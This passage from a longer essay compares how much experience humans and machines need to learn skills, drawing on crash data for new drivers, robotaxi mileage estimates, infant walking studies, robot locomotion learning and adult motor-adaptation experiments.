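Helman and colleagues also describe a survey of 911 American high-school students that measured driving experience in miles instead of months. The students reported 3.2 collisions per 10,000 miles during their first 250 miles of driving alone. The rate fell to 1.8 by 500 miles, 1.3 by 750 and about 0.7 by 1,000, then stayed between roughly 0.5 and 1.0. A thousand miles takes about 33 hours at 30 miles per hour. Adding the hours of practice before the test suggests that a new driver's crash rate becomes fairly steady after 80 to 105 hours of driving, though this estimate combines British practice hours with American crash rates.

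Some of the improvement could come from growing up rather than from practice. Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018) followed newly qualified drivers in *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, and the drivers reported changes in thrill-seeking and in how they felt about being a driver, as well as in skill. But drivers who start later also improve quickly. Weekley and colleagues' model, which adjusted for mileage, age and gender, implied about 27% fewer collisions in the second six months of driving than in the first.

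The kinds of crash that decline fastest also suggest learning. *Measuring Changes in Teenage Driver Crash Characteristics* (Foss, Martell and colleagues, 2011) examined 256,975 crashes involving North Carolina teenagers in their first three years of solo driving. Crashes fell especially fast when the teenager was turning left across traffic, pulling out of a driveway or failing to give way, while rear-end collisions fell more slowly. The researchers were surprised that these teenagers still had so much to learn about ordinary manoeuvres, because the state had already made them drive under supervision for a year.

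The overall decline in North Carolina closely fits a power curve, the usual shape of a learning curve:

y = 1.224 x^(−0.273)

Here x is the number of months since the teenager got the licence, and y is the monthly crash rate as a share of its highest value. Each doubling of x multiplies the crash rate by 2^(−0.273), or about 0.83, so the rate is about 17% lower in the fourth month than in the second, and in the twelfth than in the sixth. Each further 17% reduction takes twice as long as the one before.

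### What a learner brings to the first lesson

A 17-year-old learning to drive already knows how to see. Sutskever recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough for driving, although a child of that age spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. The learner also knows from walking, running and cycling how a scene shifts as they move through it, and can guess from a glance or a change of pace that someone is about to step off the kerb. From years as a passenger and pedestrian, they know what traffic lights mean, how cars queue and merge, and what normal driving looks like.

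Roads also make driving easier to learn, because engineers and lawmakers have spent more than a century adapting signs, lane markings, signals and traffic rules to human eyesight and reaction times. Brake lights and indicators show what other drivers are doing. Self-driving cars use the same roads, but a teenager who doesn't know a rule can look it up in a handbook.

The crash records suggest that this knowledge does not cover how to judge other traffic. Beginners get basic control of the car within hours, but Simons-Morton and Ehsani report that nobody knows how much practice it takes to judge the speed, position and intentions of other vehicles reliably. Turning left across traffic requires this judgement. Beginners can see the oncoming car, but walking has given them little practice in estimating when it will arrive or how quickly their own car will clear the gap. Handling the car also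 takes up most of their attention, which leaves less for watching traffic.

A learner's sense of how well they are driving is also part of their prior knowledge, and Sutskever thinks it explains how a teenager can improve without constant correction from a teacher. This sense is not fully reliable. Test takers in *Driving test changes in 2017* were more confident that they could drive unsupervised than that they would pass, yet the risk is highest when they drive alone. Most mistakes don't cause a crash, so drivers often don't find out that they made one.

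Helman and colleagues conclude that conventional driver training helps people pass the test but does little or nothing to reduce their later crashes. The main exception in their review is training in spotting hazards. Weekley and colleagues randomly assigned learners to be offered an app for logging practice, online hazard training or a safety course. None of these reduced collisions, but too few learners used them for this to be strong evidence. Most of the improvement after the test seems to come from driving alone.

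### Counting sixteen years of life

Knoche says people are "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". But Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that even if all 16 years of a teenager's life count as training data, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much.

Checking this claim means converting both sides to hours. Sixteen years at 15 waking hours a day is 87,600 hours. The figures available for the companies are in miles. In August, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported more than 200 million fully autonomous miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). In late October, Alphabet's chief executive put the total above 300 million, according to the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体 in *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*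 (2026) gives a growth rate of about 50 million miles a quarter, which is hard to reconcile with these totals unless the August total was already well above 200 million or the counts cover different kinds of driving. The table uses the larger total.

Kothari reported in early December 2026, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, that Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than 10 million miles. Tesla did not say whether this includes miles with a human supervisor on board. The figure excludes customers' cars, which drive themselves under the owner's supervision and cover far more miles. The last row of the table illustrates that larger scale.

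| Miles driven | Hours at 30 mph | Compared with 16 waking years (87,600 hours) | Compared with an hour a day in or near traffic (5,840 hours) | Compared with 71.5 hours of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million (Tesla's robotaxis) | 333,000 | 4 times | 57 times | 4,700 times |
| 300 million (Waymo) | 10 million | 114 times | 1,700 times | 140,000 times |
| 10 billion (illustration) | 333 million | 3,800 times | 57,000 times | 4.7 million times |

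On these assumptions, Patel's claim does not hold for Waymo's mileage. The ratio is about two orders of magnitude, and at 50 million miles a quarter Waymo would need more than another 11 years to reach three. The claim holds for a fleet that has driven between about 2.6 billion and 26 billion miles. If the cars average 15 miles per hour, as they might in city traffic, every ratio doubles, but Waymo's is still well short of three orders of magnitude.

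The ratio depends more on which human hours are counted than on the speed. Counting all of a child's waking hours assumes that an hour in a classroom teaches as much about driving as an hour in a car. Counting only an hour a day in or near traffic raises Waymo's ratio to about 1,700, within Patel's range, but leaves out the general skills of seeing and moving that a child learns indoors. The right number lies between the two, and no experiment shows where.

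Miles driven are also a poor measure of training data. A car can carry passengers without a driver only once it drives well, so most of Waymo's autonomous miles came after the learning that made them possible. Engineers also have little reason to train on every uneventful mile. But the total excludes simulated driving and test drives with a human at the wheel. These systems could have needed much less data than the mileage suggests, or much more.

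New drivers and robotaxi companies also aim for different levels of skill. The novices that Weekley and colleagues followed reported 0.044 collisions per thousand miles in their first year. Over 300 million miles, that rate would produce about 13,000 collisions. No robotaxi company could operate with such a record, and Waymo says, based on its own safety data, that its cars already make the roads safer. Because serious crashes are rare, a company's cars must also drive a very large number of miles to show that they have fewer of them.

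If the North Carolina curve continued indefinitely, halving the crash rate would take about 13 times as many months of driving, and cutting it to a tenth would take about 4,600 times as many. Two equally good learners could therefore need months of driving that differ by a factor of several thousand if one of them had to be ten times safer. This is only an illustration, since the data stop at three years and part of the decline may come from drivers growing up.

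### Equal data for people and machines

Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of practice with Waymo's mileage is unfair, and proposes giving the machine experience comparable to a person's. Any existing general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching YouTube and reading books, then get 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He argues that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he reasons, someone would already have used this approach, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

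There would be enough data. Eighteen years at 15 waking hours a day is about 98,600 hours, or 3 million miles at 30 miles per hour, which Waymo's fleet covers in under a week. The challenge therefore avoids most of the uncertainty in the mileage comparison, but "as well as a person" still needs a definition, because matching a driver who has just passed the test would be much easier than matching an experienced one.

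Knoche's main objection is that a self-driving car's hardware limits the size of its model. The car has to react within a fraction of a second, so the model must run on a computer in the car. A small model may need far more driving data than a large one to reach the same skill. Knoche imagines a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari agent that plans inside a learned world model. This version would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current in-car computer, and he gives it a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied real driving.

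Byrnes rejects the size explanation, and it does seem to explain less than Knoche needs it to. Model size limits what a company can sell, but a research group only has to show that the method works. It could run the large model in a data centre connected to a driving simulator, or use a slow car on a closed track. If that succeeded, the large model could produce training examples for a smaller one that fits in a car. The cost of the large model might still explain why nobody has tried.

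Knoche's imagined system also answers a somewhat different challenge from Byrnes's, which is whether a machine can turn experience of other things into driving skill. Two years of driving at 15 hours a day is about 11,000 hours. That is a tiny fraction of Waymo's mileage, but it is 365 times the 30 hours Byrnes allows, and all of it is driving. Knoche accepts that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for training a world model whose knowledge carries over to new tasks. He expects them to resemble existing methods and to need more computation.

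Even so, Byrnes's challenge can't show that the human learning algorithm is better. It gives the person and the machine the same 18 years, but the person also starts with an inherited prior, which Sutskever considers large for vision and movement, two of the abilities driving relies on most. An algorithm could fail the challenge because it learns less from each hour, because it lacks that prior, or for both reasons.

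## Learning to walk

Sutskever told Patel that he expects humans to inherit a large prior for movement because all our ancestors had to get around. Infants do inherit a good deal, but they also practise for months before they walk well, and much of what they learn in one posture doesn't help them in the next.

### Thousands of steps a day

Most early research on walking had infants walk in a straight line along a mat. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University, and her colleagues instead recorded how infants move during free play. According to Jarrett's *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?* (2012), the team filmed 151 infants aged 11 to 19 months as they played near a caregiver. Some could only crawl, some had just taken their first steps and others had been walking for months.

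Infants aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour, although they were moving only about a third of the time. At that rate, in six hours, about half of a waking day, a toddler would take roughly 14,000 steps, fall 100 times and travel more than four kilometres. These totals are extrapolated from an hour or less of play per infant. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* uses a lower figure, about 9,000 steps a day. The two daily figures give a range of 270,000 to 430,000 steps a month.

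In six hours of play, a toddler moves for about two hours. In a month, a toddler therefore gets about as much practice as a British learner driver has before passing the test, yet skilled walking takes many months. *Infant Locomotor Development*, from CARTA, a research centre on human origins, reports that children develop a typical adult walk at six to seven years of age.

*The Costs and Benefits of Development* (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014) reports that 12-month-olds who had just started walking fell 32 times an hour, while experienced crawlers of the same age fell 17 times. The new walkers took 1,456 steps an hour and the crawlers 636, so the walkers got more practice for each fall, about 45 steps compared with 37. Walking also let them see across the room and carry things.

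### Learning each posture separately

Infants also have to learn what their bodies can manage. *Specificity of Learning* (Adolph, 2000) tested this with 19 nine-month-olds at the edge of a gap 76 cm deep. A toy on the far side tempted them to lean across, and an experimenter caught them if they fell. Each infant faced the gap both sitting, which they had practised for 104 days on average, and crawling, which they had practised for 45. Adolph first found the widest gap each infant could manage in each posture, on average 27 cm sitting and 10 cm crawling, and then offered wider ones.

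When sitting, the infants judged their limits well and fell on 19% of trials in which the gap was too wide. When crawling, they fell on 61%. Six of them tried to crawl over every gap, including one of 90 cm. The infants didn't learn from falling. When Adolph presented the same gap again after a fall, they tried to cross it 88% of the time. A second experiment with 17 other infants and a redesigned apparatus gave the same results. Adults playing a new video game, by contrast, learn to avoid a deadly object after a handful of encounters.

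Adolph had found the same pattern on slopes. New crawlers plunged headfirst down slopes far too steep for them. Over several weeks they learned to slide down them or avoid them. When they began to walk, they tried to walk down slopes they had recently avoided as crawlers, and they took as long to learn the second time as they had the first.

Infants can become much worse at judging slopes and drops when they start to walk. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda report that experienced 12-month-old crawlers can tell safe slopes from risky ones to within 2 degrees, and safe drops from risky ones to within a centimetre. Infants of the same age who had just begun to walk stepped over the edge of a 50-degree slope on 75% of trials and off a 90 cm drop on 50%. When researchers placed new walkers on their hands and knees at the top of a steep slope, about half the time the infants stood up, walked over the edge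 and fell.

Adolph's explanation is that every posture poses a separate balance problem. The body pivots at the hips when sitting, at the wrists when crawling and at the ankles when walking. Each posture also uses different muscles and gives a different view of the ground, so with each new posture an infant has to relearn how far the body can lean before it falls.

These results count against infants learning a general fear of heights, or a general rule that air can't hold them up, since either would protect them in every posture. According to the Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD), experienced walkers also don't seem to fear heights, since they refuse to walk off a large drop but will back or scoot down it. The infants weren't simply trusting the experimenter to catch them, because the same experimenter stood by when they refused to lean too far while sitting.

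Some learning does transfer. None of the infants in the slope study had met slopes outside the laboratory, and a comparison group that hadn't practised on the laboratory slopes judged them just as well, so ordinary practice on flat ground was enough. The infants' judgement also kept improving as their bodies grew and slopes that had been too steep one week became manageable the next. Adolph concludes that infants learn to detect the limits of their balance in a given posture, rather than which slopes or gaps are dangerous.

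Learned prior knowledge can therefore be broad in one way and narrow in another. An infant's crawling experience helps it on terrain it has never seen, but not when it stands upright. Hours spent on one skill may add very little to another that looks closely related, which is another reason not to count all of a teenager's waking hours as preparation for driving. Adults' movement skills may transfer better than infants' do.

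### What infants inherit

Some animals need almost no practice to walk. Hoofed animals walk within hours of birth, and Adolph notes that chicks and goats avoid a large drop even with no experience of moving around. A newborn foal has never walked, so its genes and its development in the womb must supply most of what it needs to walk.

Human infants may have similar machinery that matures later relative to birth. In *A unifying model for timing of walking onset* (2009), Martin Garwicz and two colleagues compared 24 mammal species, counting the time to the first steps from conception instead of birth. Adult brain mass then accounted for 94% of the variation between species, and a difference in limb anatomy accounted for another 3.8%. According to Live Science's *Study Reveals Why Infants Can't Walk*, this difference is whether an animal stands with its heels on the ground, as people do, or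 on its toes, as horses do. The model accurately predicted the age at which humans start walking. People walk late because they grow large brains, and other mammals with brains of that size would walk just as late.

Large animals that must run soon after birth appear to do more of their development before birth. According to *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species*, sheep and elk have long pregnancies and are born further along the same schedule, rather than having brains that mature faster.

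This is strong evidence that maturation sets the approximate time at which walking begins, but weaker evidence about how much infants must learn. A human infant who walks at 12 months does so about 21 months after conception, so practice could shift the age by two months and change that total by only a tenth. Such a small difference would be hard to detect with a model that spans species from elephant shrews to camels. The date of an animal's first step also doesn't indicate how well it walks or how much practice it will need to walk better.

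Muscle recordings show more directly what newborns already have. Babies held upright with their feet on a surface make stepping movements, although they can't support or balance themselves. *Locomotor primitives in newborn babies and their development* (2011) measured the activity of many leg muscles at once in newborns, toddlers, preschool children and adults. The researchers then looked for a few timing patterns that could be combined to reproduce the activity of all the muscles.

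Researchers found two patterns of muscle activity in newborns. *Evolutionary and Developmental Modules* explains that one is active while the leg supports the body and the other while the leg swings forward. Toddlers taking their first independent steps had kept both and added two more, timed to when the foot lands and when it leaves the ground. These probably help to brake the body and push it forward. The same researchers found very similar patterns in rats, cats, macaques and guineafowl. Babies born without most of their brain also make stepping movements, so the newborn patterns probably come from the spinal cord and brainstem.

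The inherited part of walking is then a rough rhythm, which takes little to specify, and later development refines it. Two results complicate this account. *Distinct locomotor precursors in newborn babies* found that newborns kick and step with different sets of muscle patterns, and that kicking already uses as many timing patterns as adult walking does, so the number of patterns doesn't simply grow from two to four. *Generating variability from motor primitives during infant locomotor development* followed 18 infants from about four days old to the start of walking at about 14 months. The newborns had few patterns but varied how they used them from one movement to the next as much as they could. Toddlers had more patterns and used them more consistently. Newborns seem to start with a few inherited patterns and try them in many combinations, which is a form of learning that begins at birth,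 or perhaps earlier, since babies also move in the womb.

Genes also affect when children begin to walk. A study of more than 70,000 infants, *Genome-wide association meta-analysis of age at onset of walking*, linked genetic variants that delay walking to larger motor areas in the newborn brain. The genes involved are especially active in the brain between 19 and 24 weeks after conception, long before a child could practise walking.

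### When cultures restrict or encourage movement

If learning to walk depended on maturation alone, it wouldn't matter how much infants moved. Child-rearing customs that restrict movement provide a rough test. In Tajikistan, families keep infants in a cradle called a gahvora, which binds the arms, legs and body. Karasik, Robinson and Dodojonova (2026), in *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect*, report that three-month-olds spend 18 to 22 hours a day in it.

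The Association for Psychological Science's *Culture is Bound to Shape Motor Development* reports that about half of Tajik eight-month-olds could sit alone, compared with 90% under the World Health Organization's standard. Tajik infants also crawled, stood and walked later, and those who spent more hours in the cradle tended to be slower to crawl and walk. By age four they had all caught up.

The gahvora seems to leave the ability to learn intact. Karasik and colleagues tied one ankle of each of 26 three-month-olds to a hanging mobile with a ribbon, so that kicking moved the mobile. Within minutes, the infants were kicking more with that leg than with the other. They kept kicking at a raised rate after the researchers disconnected the ribbon.

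Tajik infants do get practice before they walk. At 12 months they had about two more hours of unrestricted movement on the floor each day than American infants, who spend much of their time in high chairs, car seats and carriers. The cradle may delay practice more than it reduces the total. Other customs that restrict movement vary in their effects. Karasik and colleagues' review describes Chinese infants who lay in sand-filled bags for more than 16 hours a day and were late to sit and walk. Navajo infants on cradleboards showed no detectable delay, but they slept through most of their time on the board and used it less as they grew.

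Encouragement has the opposite effect. *Relationships Between Cultural Factors and Motor Abilities in Autistic and Non-Autistic Children* reports that in a study of six countries, 92% of Cameroonian and 67% of Kenyan five-month-olds sat independently, compared with 17–25% of American, South Korean and Argentinian infants and no Italian ones. With only 12 infants from each country, a single child changes a percentage by about eight points, but the difference between 92% and zero is too large to dismiss. Mothers in Kenya and Cameroon often set their babies down without support, which gives them practice. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* reports that in a Jamaican community where caregivers massage and stretch their babies, infants sat and walked earlier than others.

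Cultures differ in more than practice, so training studies are a better test of its effects. *Stimulating the motor development of very premature infants* cites earlier work in which daily stepping from birth helped infants to walk sooner and better. In its own trial, very premature infants who trained on a small wheeled board crawled more maturely at nine months than those who didn't, but the researchers found no benefit for walking. That fits Adolph's view that each posture needs separate learning. However, an older experiment suggests otherwise, because daily supported crawling from four months of age led infants to both crawl and walk earlier.

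Practice and maturation evidently both matter. Practice can shift a milestone by weeks or months, but children with very different early experience still end up walking. The minimum amount of practice needed is unknown, because no culture prevents movement altogether. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* notes that nobody has measured how many leg movements an infant needs to make before it can walk.

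### Robots that learn to walk

Robots can learn to walk in far less time. In 2022, Smith and colleagues' *A Walk in the Park* described a four-legged robot that learned to walk in 20 minutes by reinforcement learning in the real world. In Wu and colleagues' *DayDreamer*, from the same year, a robot that learned a world model as it moved was walking after about an hour. Neither robot had trained in simulation first. These results complicate Sutskever's remark to Patel that training a robot in the real world to pick up a new skill as quickly as a person seems "very out of reach". He was thinking of dexterity, and walking turned out to be much easier for robots to learn than skilled use of the hands.

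Most work since then has trained robots in simulation and transferred the result to a real machine. Hu, Shi and colleagues write in *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) that humanoid robots still rarely learn directly in the real world, because learning there is slow, raises safety problems and needs rewards that are hard to design. They had a robotic arm support and guide a humanoid while it practised, much as a parent holds a toddler's hands. The humanoid learned a swing-up movement from scratch, but it had learned to walk in simulation and practised in the real world only to control its walking speed more precisely.

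By 2026, researchers were working on harder problems than walking on flat ground. *GaitSpan* (2026) extends a humanoid's walking into running, and *Terrain-Grounded Imagination* (2026) uses a world model to train legged robots that perceive the terrain. *HumanoidNDM* (2026) addresses the mismatch between training and real use when humanoids copy recorded movements, and *SHOES* (2026) adapts legged robots' simulated skills to real hardware. Training has also become very fast, as in Seo and colleagues' *Learning sim-to-real humanoid locomotion in 15 minutes* (2025).

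The robot gets far more than 15 minutes of practice in those 15 minutes of computing, because simulators train thousands of copies of it at once. If 4,000 copies each moved at normal speed, they would gain 1,000 hours of experience in 15 minutes. A toddler who moves for two hours a day would need about 16 months to match that. On these illustrative numbers, the simulated robot has practised as much as a child has by the age of two, and only the real-world part of its learning is short.

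The 2022 robots avoid this problem because all their practice was real, but comparing them with infants is still unfair to the infants. An infant's legs lengthen and its muscles strengthen while it learns, and its nervous system is still developing. Engineers finish a robot's body before training begins and give it motors strong enough to carry it. The 2022 robots also had four legs, which makes balance much easier. Their task was narrow, whereas the handbook chapter *Motor Development* (2015) points out that toddlers walk, talk, look around and deal with people and objects at the same time.

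In other respects the infant has the advantage. A newborn starts with muscle patterns that evolution has tuned over hundreds of millions of years, and infants have about a year to kick, sit and crawl before their first steps. The robots learned from scratch, although engineers gave them something like a prior by choosing the shape of their legs and writing a reward that scored their movements. An infant has no such score, but the pleasure of reaching a toy or a parent may serve a similar purpose.

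The year infants take to prepare for walking is therefore weak evidence of how much practice walking requires in principle. A robot with a fixed, well-designed body and an ordinary learning algorithm can learn a basic gait in under an hour, without a built-in walking rhythm. Infants spend much of that year growing a body and brain that can walk at all, and learning to cope with stairs, slopes, toys and people as well as flat ground.

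## Learning a new movement as an adult

An adult who takes up typing or skiing has a fully grown body and decades of practice at moving it. Experiments on adults therefore show more clearly than studies of infants do how knowledge gained from experience affects the learning of a new movement. This knowledge usually helps, but it can also interfere.

For eight days in 1896, the psychologist George Stratton wore glasses that turned his view upside down. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, quotes his description of his first movements with them as "awkward, uncertain, and full of surprises". His coordination gradually returned. Laboratories now distort the movement of a cursor instead of the whole view, which lets them measure which distortions people find hard and how quickly they recover.

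### Adjusting an old skill or building a new one

In a typical experiment, a person moves a handle without seeing their hand, and a cursor on a screen shows where the hand is. The experimenter then changes how the cursor responds, for example by rotating its path by 40°, so that a reach straight ahead sends the cursor off to one side. People start to correct for this within tens of reaches. Researchers call this correction adaptation. The learner adjusts the settings of an existing controller, the process that turns a goal and what the eyes see into muscle commands.

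De novo learning means building a new controller because no adjustment of the old one would work. The standard way to distinguish it from adaptation is to remove the distortion. People who have adapted to a rotation keep compensating for it and miss in the opposite direction, an error called an aftereffect. After de novo learning, people switch back to the old controller and reach normally.

A mirror reversal, in which the cursor goes left when the hand goes right, seems to require de novo learning. The reason is clearest in a simple model where the learner corrects each reach by a fraction k of the last error. Let h be the direction of the hand and t the direction of the target, both measured as angles from straight ahead. If the computer rotates the cursor by r, the error is

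e = h + r − t

and subtracting ke from h makes the next error (1 − k)e, which is smaller. If the computer mirrors the cursor, the error is

e = −h − t

and the same correction makes the next error (1 + k)e, which is larger. With k = 0.1 and an initial error of 40°, five reaches bring the error down to 24° under the rotation and up to 64° under the mirror. A habit that fixes rotations makes mirror reversals worse.

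*Mirror reversal and visual rotation are learned and consolidated via separate mechanisms* (Telgen, Parvin and Diedrichsen, 2014) compared the two distortions. Fifteen young adults made about 1,400 reaches over two days with a rotated cursor, and another fifteen did the same with a mirrored one. Both distortions required the same 40° change in the direction of the hand. The researchers told everyone what the distortion was, but sounded a buzzer if anyone took longer than about 0.4 seconds to start moving, which left little time to think.

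| Measure | Rotation | Mirror reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time to start a reach when the distortion began | 45 milliseconds | 145 milliseconds |
| Accuracy of the most hurried reaches | As good as that of slower ones | Worse, and at first the fastest reaches set off in the old direction |
| Automatic correction when the cursor jumped sideways in mid-reach | In the right direction at once | Still began in the wrong direction after two sessions |
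| Change between the two sessions | Partly forgotten, with the error rising from 8.7° to 14.7° | Improved without practice |

The last two results for the mirror come from another 61 people. The correction test for rotation used a 60° rotation and another 18 people.

Telgen and colleagues note that the two distortions look about equally difficult mathematically, since each is a simple change to the formula that links hand and cursor. They suggest that the mirror is harder because of people's past experience. Other research has found that people tend to treat a reaching error as a rotation when its cause is ambiguous. Because the kind of learner, the equipment and the size of the change were the same for both distortions, the comparison is good evidence that a prior can make one task much harder than an otherwise similar one.

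People can also cope with a mirror by using the old controller and deliberately aiming at the target's reflection. Yang, Cowan and Haith (2021), in *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control*, tried to prevent this by having people follow a target that moved unpredictably, at up to about two cycles a second. Re-aiming typically adds about 300 milliseconds of planning to each movement, making it too slow to follow such a target. In a single session, ten people practised with a 90° rotation and ten with a mirror.

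By the end of the session, the rotation group had turned its movements by 72.5° of the required 90°. When the cursor went back to normal, the aftereffect was 32.4°, so adaptation accounts for less than half of what the group learned. The mirror group had no clear aftereffect. It followed the slow parts of the target's motion correctly, but in the fast parts it went on moving much as it had before the reversal. On average, its movements lagged behind the target by 191 milliseconds more than normal, a smaller delay than re-aiming would have added. Yang and colleagues conclude that both groups had begun to build a new controller within the session, the rotation group alongside its adaptation, though the mirror group's controller still worked only at low speed.

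Unconscious adaptation also seems to have a ceiling. Earlier studies found that it changes the direction of a reach by only about 15–25°, however large the rotation. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* found that this limit persisted for most people over several days, although in two participants the unconscious process may eventually have replaced deliberate aiming. Heirani Moghaddam, Cressman and Manson (2026), in *Implicit processes do not contribute to learning to reach*, tested 42 people with distortions of only 20°. People can learn a rotation of that size without noticing, but unconscious learning did not help the participants with a mirror reversal of the same size.

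### Why practice takes days even when the rule is known

In *De novo motor learning of a bimanual control task over multiple days*, Haith, Yang and colleagues (2021) gave people a cursor that they had to steer with both hands. The movements were familiar and the participants knew exactly how their hands controlled the cursor, yet they struggled at first. After four days of practice, they were almost as good as with a normal cursor. They showed no aftereffects. They were also slow at first to respond when the target jumped mid-movement, and became quick only with practice.

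This complicates the explanation of sample efficiency in the first section. The bounds there give the number of examples that is enough to find the right rule, but these learners knew the rule before the first trial and needed days of practice to apply it quickly. Some of the practice that a human skill takes therefore has little to do with gathering information. In this respect, people learn less efficiently than a computer program can, since a program that received the same rule could apply it at full speed immediately.

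How long de novo learning takes depends on the level of performance required. *Distinct learning, retention, and generalization patterns in de novo learning* found no evidence that 32 people trained on both a 30° rotation and a mirror reversal learned the rotation faster than the reversal. In a second study of 63 people, learning of the mirror reversal lasted at least three days. People can evidently learn to hit targets with a mirrored cursor quite quickly, possibly because deliberate aiming can make up for the missing controller when there is time for it. Fast, automatic control takes longer to develop, and Telgen and colleagues found that it was still incomplete after two sessions.

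### How earlier practice speeds up later learning

Someone who has ridden many kinds of bicycle can quickly get used to a new one. Braun, Aertsen and colleagues (2009) consider two possible reasons in *Motor Task Variation Induces Structural Learning*. The new bicycle may be similar to one the rider already knows, or the rider may have learned how bicycles differ from one another and so has only those few things to adjust. The researchers call the second possibility structural learning.

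To test it, they had one group make 800 reaches with a rotated cursor. The angle changed at random every eight reaches, up to 90° in either direction. The average rotation was zero, so learning only the average would not have helped. A control group reached with a normal cursor. Both groups then faced a fixed rotation of 60°, and the group with varied practice made smaller errors over the first ten reaches and moved faster.

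Memory of similar angles doesn't explain this. A third group made 800 practice reaches. Roughly 180 of them used rotations of exactly 60°, in one direction or the other, and the rest used distortions that also stretched and skewed the cursor's path. This group's total error over each movement was about as large as the control group's, and its initial aim was worse.

The advantage of knowing the structure is easy to state mathematically. Suppose the hand moves x to the right and y forwards, and the computer multiplies and adds these to place the cursor:

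cursor right = ax + by

cursor forwards = cx + dy

A general distortion of this kind has four unknown numbers. If the learner knows that it is a rotation by an angle φ (phi), then a = d = cos φ, c = sin φ and b = −sin φ, which leaves only one unknown. Each reach supplies two equations, so one accurately observed reach is enough to find the angle, while a general distortion takes two reaches in different directions. Real learners adjust gradually and need many more reaches. The varied practice reduced the number of possibilities the learner had to consider, as the papaya visitor's experience of other fruit did.

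Varied practice also reduced interference. Learning to compensate for a rotation normally makes the opposite rotation harder to learn, but the varied group was much less affected when the researchers switched from 60° in one direction to 60° in the other.

The same knowledge can mislead people. In another experiment, people practised in three dimensions with rotations that were always horizontal or always vertical. When those who had practised with horizontal rotations were given a vertical one, they first made some of their corrections horizontally. Like the players who walked straight to the princess in the game described earlier, they explored in the wrong direction because of what they expected.

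It's less clear what people learn in such experiments. *Structural Learning in a Visuomotor Adaptation Task Is Explicitly Accessible* found that the benefit was specific to the kind of distortion people had practised and came from deliberate re-aiming. What carries over may therefore be partly conscious knowledge of what to expect, with little change in the controller itself. *De novo motor learning creates structure in neural activity that shapes adaptation* trained simulated neural networks to reach. Two sets of networks could perform the same movements equally well and still respond in opposite ways to the same distortion, depending on how they had first learned the movements. Having learned more movements often helped, but only when the new distortion fitted the structure that earlier learning had created.

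People also gain this kind of prior knowledge from everyday life. In 2014, Kunlin Wei and colleagues compared people who did not use computers with computer users of similar age and education. Both groups learned equally fast to reach with a distorted cursor, but the non-users' learning carried over less to directions they hadn't practised. Two weeks of intensive computer training removed the difference.

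Almost everyone who takes part in such experiments has used a computer for years. They have already learned to move a cursor up by pushing a mouse away, so typical results for cursor tasks reflect that experience as well as the reaches made in the laboratory. In this study, computer experience made each lesson apply more widely, which also reduces the practice needed, but it did not make people learn faster.

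### Which changes the brain can learn in a day

Reaching experiments can't show directly why one mapping is harder to learn than another, because researchers see the movement but not the brain activity that produced it. A brain–computer interface turns recorded brain activity into the movement of a cursor. Researchers choose how each pattern of activity moves the cursor, so they know exactly what activity the learner's brain has to produce.

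Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, studied two rhesus monkeys that moved a cursor with signals from 85 to 91 electrodes in the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement. Many neurons there raise and lower their activity together, so the brain normally produces only a small fraction of the possible combinations of activity. About ten underlying patterns could describe most of this shared activity. The researchers call the set of combinations that these patterns can produce the "intrinsic manifold".

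Each day the monkeys began with a mapping they could use easily, which the researchers then changed in one of two ways. A change within the manifold gave the monkeys' usual patterns new effects on the cursor, so they could regain control by using familiar patterns in new situations. After a change outside the manifold, good control required combinations of activity that the neurons did not normally produce. In an account by the US National Institutes of Health, Patrick Sadtler compares the task to using a computer mouse turned upside down in your hand, except that the mouse is inside the brain.

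One monkey had 600 attempts with each new mapping and the other had 400. With mappings within the manifold, they regained good control in a single session and had a brief aftereffect when the old mapping returned, but with mappings outside it they stayed impaired and had no aftereffect. The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations for this difference. Both types of change disrupted control equally at first and required similar changes in the behaviour of individual neurons. The monkeys also did not get better at learning new mappings during the study, unlike the people in the experiment with varied rotations.

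A brain's existing patterns of activity act somewhat like the set of rules a learner is willing to consider, described in the first section. A learner can find a solution inside the set quickly, but may not find one outside it that day, even with hundreds of attempts and constant feedback. The experiment doesn't show how far these patterns are inherited, because the monkeys were seven and eight years old and had been shaped by both their genes and years of moving.

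Sadtler and colleagues suggested that learning outside the manifold might take several days of practice and might change the manifold itself. A 2019 follow-up by Emily Oby and colleagues supported this. When they introduced the difficult mappings in small steps over several days, the monkeys' brains began to produce new patterns of activity that improved their control of the cursor. The limit therefore applies to what a brain can learn quickly.

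Learning a new skill may not always require new patterns of muscle output. In *De novo sensorimotor learning through reuse of movement components*, people spent five days learning a task controlled by two muscles that don't normally work together, which the researchers chose to reduce the influence of earlier experience. People still improved mainly by getting better at choosing and timing muscle outputs they could already produce. The researchers aren't sure whether this is true of de novo learning in general. If it is, even a skill that needs a new controller relies on a repertoire the learner spent years acquiring.

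Some participants in that study had a mapping that matched their existing associations between body and task, and others had one that conflicted with those associations. The two groups learned in much the same way, but performance tended to vary more throughout in the group with the conflicting mapping.

### People and robots learning to use robot arms

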